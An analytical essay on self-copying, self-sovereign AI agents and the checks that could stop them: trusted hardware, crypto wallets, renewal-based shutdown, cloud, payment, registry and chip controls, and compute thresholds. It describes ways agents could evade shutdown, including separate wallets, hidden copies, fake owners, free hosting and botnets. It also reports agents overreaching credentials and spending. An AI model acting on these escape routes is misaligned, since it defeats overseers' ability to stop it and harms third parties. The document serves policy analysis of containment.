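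The company can still switch off its server. Allen and colleagues distinguish between keeping a computation correct, keeping it secret and keeping it available. Trusted execution environments help with correctness and secrecy, but they stop running when the server loses power. Public blockchains are designed for availability, since thousands of computers run them and no single owner can turn them off. An agent becomes much harder to stop if it has sealed keys, money on a blockchain and the ability to rent new machines.

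Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, describe how an agent can generate its keys inside a trusted execution environment, so that even the person who deployed it cannot extract them or sign in its place. If that person dies, the agent keeps trading and paying its bills. It may run out of money and stop, but anyone can restart it by sending it more.

Their paper is a work of speculative design that presents an imaginary technical standard from 2035, under which every such agent must have a human owner and an heir. Hu and Fangting then try to defeat their own rule, and end with an agent that hires people to pass identity checks and registers a fictitious human as its owner. The scenario shows why a requirement to have an owner is weak if software can produce convincing evidence of one.

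Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the blockchain many of these projects depend on, made a related objection to Automaton. Bankless reports that he thinks lengthening the feedback loop between humans and AI is the wrong direction.

### Self-sovereign agents

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call a system self-sovereign if it can keep itself running without people by acquiring and spending its own resources. They describe four levels:

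- At level 1, an agent uses tools but depends on a human sponsor for accounts and computing. The sponsor can stop it by ending the program or cancelling its credentials.
- At level 2, it controls its own money and earns at least as much as it spends. Shutting down its one server still stops it, however much money it has.
- At level 3, it can rent new servers and start copies there, so that losing one server no longer matters.
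- At level 4, it can also rewrite its strategies and code when platforms change their rules or try to block it.

Someone could start a level 4 agent and walk away, an approach that Qu and colleagues call "launch-and-detach". They argue that the necessary parts already exist and that such agents are possible in the near term.

At level 3, they write, a family of agents can persist in the long run only if it starts new copies faster than others take them down. Even then, a small family can die out by chance. Suppose each copy starts another every 10 days and lasts 15 days before someone removes it, on average. If these events are random and independent, a family that begins with one copy has a 10/15, or 2/3, chance of dying out. With ten copies, the chance falls to (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.7%. Removing copies early is therefore much more effective than the same effort later.

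In practice, copies may not be removed independently of one another. If they all share a wallet, whoever controls it can cut them all off at once. Qu and colleagues compare a shared wallet with separate wallets for each copy, and with a compromise in which copies keep what they need and pass part of the surplus to the developer. They expect developers to prefer the shared wallet or the compromise at first, because both bring in money. Separate wallets best protect the agents from interference, including by a developer who has realised that something is wrong.

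When Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the main obstacle for agents was still earning enough to cover their own running costs. They cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance work on which an agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is a poor guide to what they could earn now. Qu and colleagues also note that few benchmarks measure both what an agent earns and what it costs to run.

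### What happened on Spore.fun

Spore.fun put agents of roughly this kind on the open internet in December 2024. Its developers were Marvin Tong and a team from Phala Network, a company that offers trusted execution environments. They adopted the principle that "AI must be created only by AI", which is nearly the opposite of the Beijing statement.

In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied the experiment through the agents' posts, their blockchain records and interviews with two developers. Each agent ran in a trusted execution environment, issued its own cryptocurrency token and paid for its computing out of the proceeds. If the token's total market value reached $500,000, the agent could produce children with slightly altered settings. If the token did not reach that value in time, for example within 14 days, the rules required the agent to destroy itself.

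Copying worked as designed. The second generation had two members, the third six, the fourth four and the fifth one. But by May 18, 2025, all 13 copies were gone and only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Most threats to the agents came from other programs. Trading bots monitored the wallets that paid for new agents and bought up each new token as soon as it appeared, which wiped out an early generation of agents. The developers changed the launch procedure in response, and later changed it again.

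Those changes show that the agents were less independent than the project's principle implied. The developers could alter the code of later generations and had a "killswitch" that could end any agent. The social network X could also silence the agents by suspending their accounts. The protected hardware kept people from interfering with an agent's computation, but the agent still depended on things outside that hardware, such as its account on X.

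The experiment is mild evidence against the fear that self-copying agents will necessarily spread once they have money and protected hardware. It is much weaker evidence about the future, because the agents ran on models from 2024 or early 2025 and their income depended on a brief fashion for joke currencies. A level 4 agent could change its business when the fashion ended.

### The 2016 DAO fork

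People once overrode a program that had no manager who could suspend it. The program was The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. In June 2016, an attacker used a flaw in its code to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth more than $50 million. The program was doing what its code allowed, and its developers could not stop it.

The program's rules prevented the attacker from moving the money again for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used that time to write a new version of the network's software, which moved the fund's ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the new version in July. This was a hard fork, a rule change after which computers running the old and new software keep separate records. Some users objected that a blockchain's results should never be rewritten, and kept running the old version. That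 version survives as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's withdrawal still stands.

Hu and Fangting take the episode to show how hard it is to halt even one rogue program. It also shows that "unstoppable" software depends on the people who run the network, who can change their minds. But the fork is a poor model for stopping agents. It needed agreement across a network of thousands of computers, which it got largely because the fund held so much of everyone's money. An agent that had stolen a few thousand dollars would not provoke the same response. Agents might also act too fast for any vote. The DAO's investors were saved partly by a delay that happened to be in the code.

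A fork can also change only what is on the blockchain. The DAO existed entirely there, but an agent's model runs on ordinary servers. A fork could take away the agent's money on that blockchain but could not shut down its program, which could keep running if the agent had paid for its servers in advance or had funds on another network.

### Separating the power to stop from the power to change

A designer can make it difficult for operators to change an agent's code while keeping it easy for them to shut the agent down. Operators need to change the code to remove the agent's limits, but they can shut it down without doing so.

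In the coding company's case, the approved code could accept a stop command from the company, the developer or a regulator acting alone. All three would have to agree to raise the limit on copies. The limit could also be a signed setting instead of part of the code, so the company could lower it from three to zero in an emergency without waiting for anyone to approve a new hash.

The renewal rule is a further safeguard because it works without a command. If the developer's server stops renewing permissions, every copy stops within 1,000 calls, including copies that nobody can find. An owner's death or bankruptcy would then stop the agents instead of leaving them running with no one in control.

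However, whoever runs the renewal server can shut down every customer's agents at once, and so can an intruder or a technical fault. A hospital is unlikely to accept that risk for an agent that monitors patients. Several independent organisations could share the task of renewal so that no single failure would shut down every agent, but an operator could then keep a forbidden agent running by deceiving or persuading just enough of them to renew it.

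The arrangement also works only for sealed weights. If the weights are public, an operator can remove both the renewal rule and the limit on copies. Someone who wants to launch a self-sovereign agent and give up control of it has a strong reason to remove them. They could then put the modified agent's keys in a trusted execution environment, which would protect it from interference as well as it protects an approved agent.

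## What outside providers can refuse to an agent

An operator who has deleted every limit from an agent's code may still need other people's computers, money and services to run it. The case against enforcement by protocol assumes that the modified agent works as well as the original. This is false wherever the agent depends on someone who checks customers and turns some of them away. Six kinds of outside party could do so:

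| Party | What it can observe | What it can refuse | What a refusal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host of a private model | Requests, accounts, payments | Further requests | Copies that use the model, and retraining of it |
| Cloud company | The customer, the machines, the traffic | Servers | Copies on its machines, and large training jobs |
| Payment service | Payer, payee, amount | A payment | Copying, if the copies cost money |
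| Identity registry | A key and what the applicant declares | An entry | Neither, unless others insist on an entry |
| Other agents | Messages and certificates | Cooperation | Neither directly |
| Chip maker | Almost nothing after the sale | A sale, or a licence for the chip | Mainly large training jobs |

### Hosts of private models

The host of a model whose weights are not public is in the strongest position to refuse, because the agent must send the host a request for every step it takes. Suppose the coding company deletes the three-copy limit from its harness and starts forty copies. The host could notice forty overlapping conversations that begin with nearly the same instructions and close the account, which would stop all forty copies.

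Self-modification is harder for the host to observe. The model can be retrained only through a service the host offers, so the host can refuse changes to the weights. But the harness, tools and notes are on the company's own machines, and the host learns about them only from what the agent sends.

A host also acts against accounts, and one operator can open several. Some operators buy access to models through another company, such as Amazon, whose Bedrock service offers models from several developers. The developer then depends on Amazon to know who the customer is.

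Others try to steal access. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an attacker who used an autonomous agent to search for cloud credentials that would give access to Bedrock. The agent probed Perplexity, an AI search company, for two weeks, at one point sending 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. The attacker rotated through more than 40 throwaway email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses to avoid blocks, but the agent got nothing from Perplexity.

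At another company, the agent found a customer's login token in the deleted history of a code repository. The token still worked, and the agent used it to obtain Amazon credentials. The attempt failed because those credentials didn't include permission to use Bedrock, not because anyone recognised the agent. With broader credentials, it would have looked like a paying customer.

An operator can also avoid the host by configuring the harness to use a downloadable model. The agent then loses any advantage the hosted model had, but that may be the only drawback.

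### Cloud companies and their customers

A cloud company knows who pays for a machine, how powerful it is, how long it runs and how much data it sends. It doesn't normally look at what the machine is doing, because customers pay for privacy, and it can't look if the machine uses a trusted execution environment. From what it knows, it can't tell whether a customer renting forty new servers is running forty copies of an agent or preparing an online shop for a sale.

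An agent usually needs only a valid account to buy services from an outside provider. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that an agent with access to its operator's Amazon account rented five large servers in May to scan a small network run by hobbyists. It spent $6,531 in 24 hours on a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The operator had set no spending limit and required no approval. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

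Cloud companies limit how many processors a new account can rent, mainly to avoid fraud and unpaid bills. This quota also limits how many copies of itself an agent can run on the account, and the agent cannot edit it. But the agent's operator can ask for a higher quota or open an account elsewhere.

Some proposals would have cloud companies make the same "know your customer" checks as banks. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. It appears never to have finalized that proposal.

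A narrower duty took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced the rule to stop restricted customers from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. It applies to customers that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

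Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, will give such customers more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Suppliers also have to ask who the data centre's customers are. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that a refusal to provide enough information counts as a warning sign. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further and says that if the data centre won't provide the information, the supplier is legally presumed to know of a forbidden use.

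The legal basis may be challenged. BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access.

The rule does very little to limit self-copying agents. It depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so an American operator can rent as many machines as before. The threshold is high even for a Chinese operator, who could run about 750 copies of a small model beneath it if each copy used one H100. The rule's method is more useful as a precedent, because a future law could require cloud companies to ask who controls the agents on their machines, and could treat a refusal to answer as a reason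 not to rent.

### Payment services

Banks and card companies know who pays whom and how much, and they can refuse a payment. In most countries they must identify their account holders, so an agent needs an account that belongs to a person or a company. Refusing payments limits copying onto rented servers, but it does not stop an agent from copying itself to a machine the operator already owns or from rewriting its own tools.

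Cryptocurrency removes much of this control because, as Allen and colleagues note, people can create accounts and move funds without registration or identification. Algithami points out that a blockchain key, unlike ordinary permissions, has no issuer who can revoke it.

An agent still faces checks when it exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary money. In 2013 guidance, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, classified exchanges as money transmitters, but not people who only hold or spend coins. An agent that wants to turn its coins into dollars will therefore usually deal with a company that has to identify its customers. Tether and Circle, which issue the largest dollar-linked coins, can also freeze balances and have done so.

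An agent can avoid the exchanges if the seller it needs accepts coins directly. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, gives the example of Venice.ai, which sells the use of downloadable models for cryptocurrency and does not require an account. An agent can pay for model use there without passing an identity check, though it still needs somewhere to run its harness.

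### Why a registry does not count agents

Hu and Long's design relies on ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for registering agents. It gives each agent a lasting entry that others can look up, along with registries for feedback on its past work and for checks of its results. These records help a stranger decide whether to deal with an agent. The standard does not limit the number of agents, because one operator can register many of them, using one wallet or several.

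The count can also be too low, because forty copies that share one key can all act under a single entry. The number of entries therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of running agents.

Computer scientists call the creation of many false identities a Sybil attack. John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed in 2002 that such attacks are always possible in practice unless a central authority vouches that different identities belong to different parties. Reputation systems alone do not prevent this, because a hundred agents with one owner can rate one another highly.

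A registry could charge a deposit for each entry. At $50 each, a hundred entries would tie up $5,000, which would deter a hobbyist more than a company. Or it could link each entry to a person. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a legal registry in which every agent has at least one identified person or company behind it. They argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. Their definition of an agent explicitly includes a copy that an agent makes of itself.

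With such a registry, an official could limit the number of agents per owner and refuse to register any beyond the limit. Someone would still have to choose the limit and stop owners from getting around it by setting up extra companies. Copies could also run unregistered. The registry would affect these copies only if banks, cloud companies and customers refused to deal with them, which is why Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents.

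A registry does even less to restrict self-modification. An entry can include the hash of an approved version, but without attestation nobody else can tell whether the registered agent is running that version.

### Refusals by other agents

Another agent can see the messages it receives and any certificate that comes with them. It can decline to trade, share data or accept work. Refusing doesn't stop a copy from running, but it could cut off the income that pays for the copy's server.

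How much a refusal achieves depends on who governs the environment where the agents interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. If a single organisation runs all the agents, it can act against any of them. If several organisations share a platform, they can agree on rules, but none of them controls the others' agents. The open internet has no central authority, and controls there depend increasingly on public infrastructure and collective action.

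Reid and colleagues list replicating agent populations as a possible failure, but they do not examine cases in which a person breaks rules after agreeing to them, which is the problem with an unwilling operator. In the open setting, an agent that refuses to deal with unregistered agents also loses good offers. If the coding company's fortieth copy offers a cheap and competent software repair, the customer's agent has to turn it down for the sake of a rule that benefits everyone else. Copies can also trade with one another, although that brings no new money into the family.

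### Limits built into chips

A chip maker normally learns nothing about how customers use its products after the sale. To refuse anything later, it would have to build the refusal into the chip. A RAND working paper from January 2024 discusses two designs:

- Under offline licensing, a chip works for a limited amount of processing and then needs a new signed code from whoever issues the licences. An issuer could refuse to renew the licence of an operator that breaks the rules.
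- In a "fixed set", chips communicate at full speed only with a small group of specified partners. This makes it hard to combine thousands of them to train a large model.

Offline licensing could affect copying, since a copy cannot run on a chip that has stopped. But the issuer would have to know what the operator was doing, because the chip performs the same arithmetic for a forbidden copy as for any other program. A fixed set would slow the training of a large successor but would not affect copies that need only one chip each.

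Nvidia's experience with a simpler limit is discouraging. In 2021, it sold graphics cards designed to run at about half speed when mining Ethereum, because miners were buying up cards meant for video games. Within weeks, Nvidia released a test version of its software that removed the limit on one model. By May 2022, outsiders had published a way to remove it from most of the others. The cards' owners had a strong financial reason to defeat the limit and physical access to the hardware, and operators of forbidden agents would have both too.

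No law in force in late 2026 appears to require either of RAND's designs, and the November export rule works through licences and customer checks. Nvidia sells a product for containing agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, its Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September 2026, keeps each agent in a sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine one that tries to leave. This may help operators who want to restrain their agents, but others can choose not to use it. A new requirement also would not apply to the phones, television boxes and older processors that people already own.

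### Compute limits and self-improvement

Outsiders can measure training better than any other form of self-modification, because a large training job occupies many processors for a long time. Laws on AI often set thresholds by the number of operations, or individual calculations, that training requires. California's law, for example, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

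A cloud company can estimate this number from its own billing records. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, a realistic rate for training. A customer with 750 of them would need just over a year to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. Training such a model in a month takes thousands of chips, and few companies can supply that many unnoticed. An operator could split the job between providers so that none sees the total, but slow connections between data centres would make the training less efficient.

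By the same arithmetic, an agent could retrain its own small model every week without ever coming near the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so retraining a 9-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or 38 hours on a single H100. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Edits to the agent's tools or notes would not count toward the threshold at all.

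Large models can also escape a limit on training computation as algorithms improve. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that were ahead of everyone else's. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes nine times the permitted amount today would fit under the limit in two years.

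McCandlish also said that the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November: pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Lower is better. Each laboratory would agree not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that laboratories must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he thinks loss alone is a poor basis for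 a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives his comparison of four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This stage can greatly increase capability without changing the pretraining loss. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining might lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach agents to pursue scores.

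Kaplan would instead combine several checks, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and independent auditors based in the laboratories. He also suggests a delay before a laboratory uses a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can verify the delay, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. Most of Kaplan's checks need access to a laboratory's models and staff, so a cloud company could not carry them out using only its own records.

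McCandlish still calls computing an essential foundation for AI research, presumably in part because researchers need processors to find better algorithms. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats limits on computing as a way to slow the growth of capability, which delaying a model's release does not do. It adds that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing as the last, so laboratories that gave up a large share of their processors would lose less ground than one might expect. A compute limit can therefore slow the training of successors if it is severe and covers experiments as well as the final training run, but it cannot distinguish training directed by people from training directed by an agent.

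### Getting by without the companies that check

Agents that copy themselves may be able to get around providers' refusals. Longterm Wiki summarises an analysis by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale. For example, they could earn money through email fraud and obtain computing power without a legal identity.

An agent may get its first servers for free. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post about agents that copy their instructions and character without copying a model, lists free hosting from Hugging Face, Oracle and Render. It also notes that users sometimes give an agent a card number or leave a browser logged in to a payment service. A payment from such an account looks like any other purchase by the account's owner. Over time, though, the agent would probably have to raise its own money.

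An agent that took over cheap household devices would not need a cloud company or have to pay one. In 2016, the operators of the Mirai botnet took over routers and cameras and used them to knock large parts of the internet offline. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who studied Mirai, tells Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that it proved such devices useful to attackers. He is less convinced by Anthropic's recent demonstration with small models, because it took place on an emulated network and the break-in was trivial. He expects AI to change the economics of such attacks more than their nature.

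However, there is also evidence that agents find it hard to get and keep servers. In UK AISI's tests, the models struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running. Those models are now old, but Albeu, an Albanian news site summarising a TechCrunch report, writes that researchers still regard obtaining and paying for servers as important obstacles outside the laboratory.

This evidence concerns agents acting alone. A human operator has a passport, a bank card and a telephone, and can pass the identity check before handing the account to the agent. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* similarly notes that resources supplied by people can remove some of the obstacles found in tests. Identity checks are therefore a much better barrier to runaway agents than to the people who launch them. Their main value against an operator is that they record a name the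 police or a court can use, as long as the documents are genuine.

Checks can be useful without stopping every copy. In the earlier example, copies last 15 days on average and start another every 10, so their number tends to grow. If refusals and failed payments stretch the 10 days to 20, each copy starts fewer than one other on average, and the copies eventually die out. A few companies that check could slow copying this much if they owned most of the suitable servers, but not if the copies moved to household devices, where removing them would also take longer.

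Outside providers are also not involved in copying that happens inside an AI company. According to Albeu, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised self-copying may be more feasible in an environment already built to run powerful models. Such an environment already has the servers, weights and software, and an agent would not need a payment card to use them. The company would have to stop the copying through its own launchers and credentials.

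### Why a provider would check at all

A protocol does not oblige a cloud company to refuse a customer. The company earns money from every server it rents out, and the harm from an agent that spreads falls mostly on other people. Unless the law or a contract requires it to check customers, or it has its own interest in doing so, it has little reason to turn away someone who pays.

Providers do have some interest in checking for fraud and abuse. Agents that use stolen cards leave unpaid bills, and other networks may block traffic from a host known for sheltering attackers. But these reasons give a provider no motive to refuse an honest customer whose agent makes more copies than the Beijing statement would allow, since that customer's bills are larger than average.

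A model developer could require Amazon by contract to enforce a limit on live sessions, and Amazon could put the same limit in its terms for customers. Legal liability might give the developer a reason to ask for this. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the Hugging Face incident. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. If the state wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to control what their models do on other people's machines.

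Enforcing a protocol against operators therefore depends on a policy that binds providers instead. Operators want to break the rule, but providers mostly do not care about it. This makes enforcement easier because there are far fewer large cloud companies and chip makers than people who can download a model, and regulators can find, inspect and fine these companies. Governments made a similar choice about money laundering when they required banks to check their customers.

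It also means that the least careful provider matters most. If nine cloud companies refuse unregistered agents and a tenth accepts them, the tenth gets those agents' business. Reid and colleagues identify such gaps, which neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. National laws close them only within a country's borders. Palisade's test agent crossed borders as easily as it moved within one region. Palisade warned that shutting down such an agent would be a "jurisdictional nightmare", as The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports.

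Governments can pressure one another, as they already do over chips. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and may respond with import restrictions or trade blacklists. That threat protects American controls on the most powerful processors. No government has yet made a comparable threat over servers rented to an agent that copies itself.
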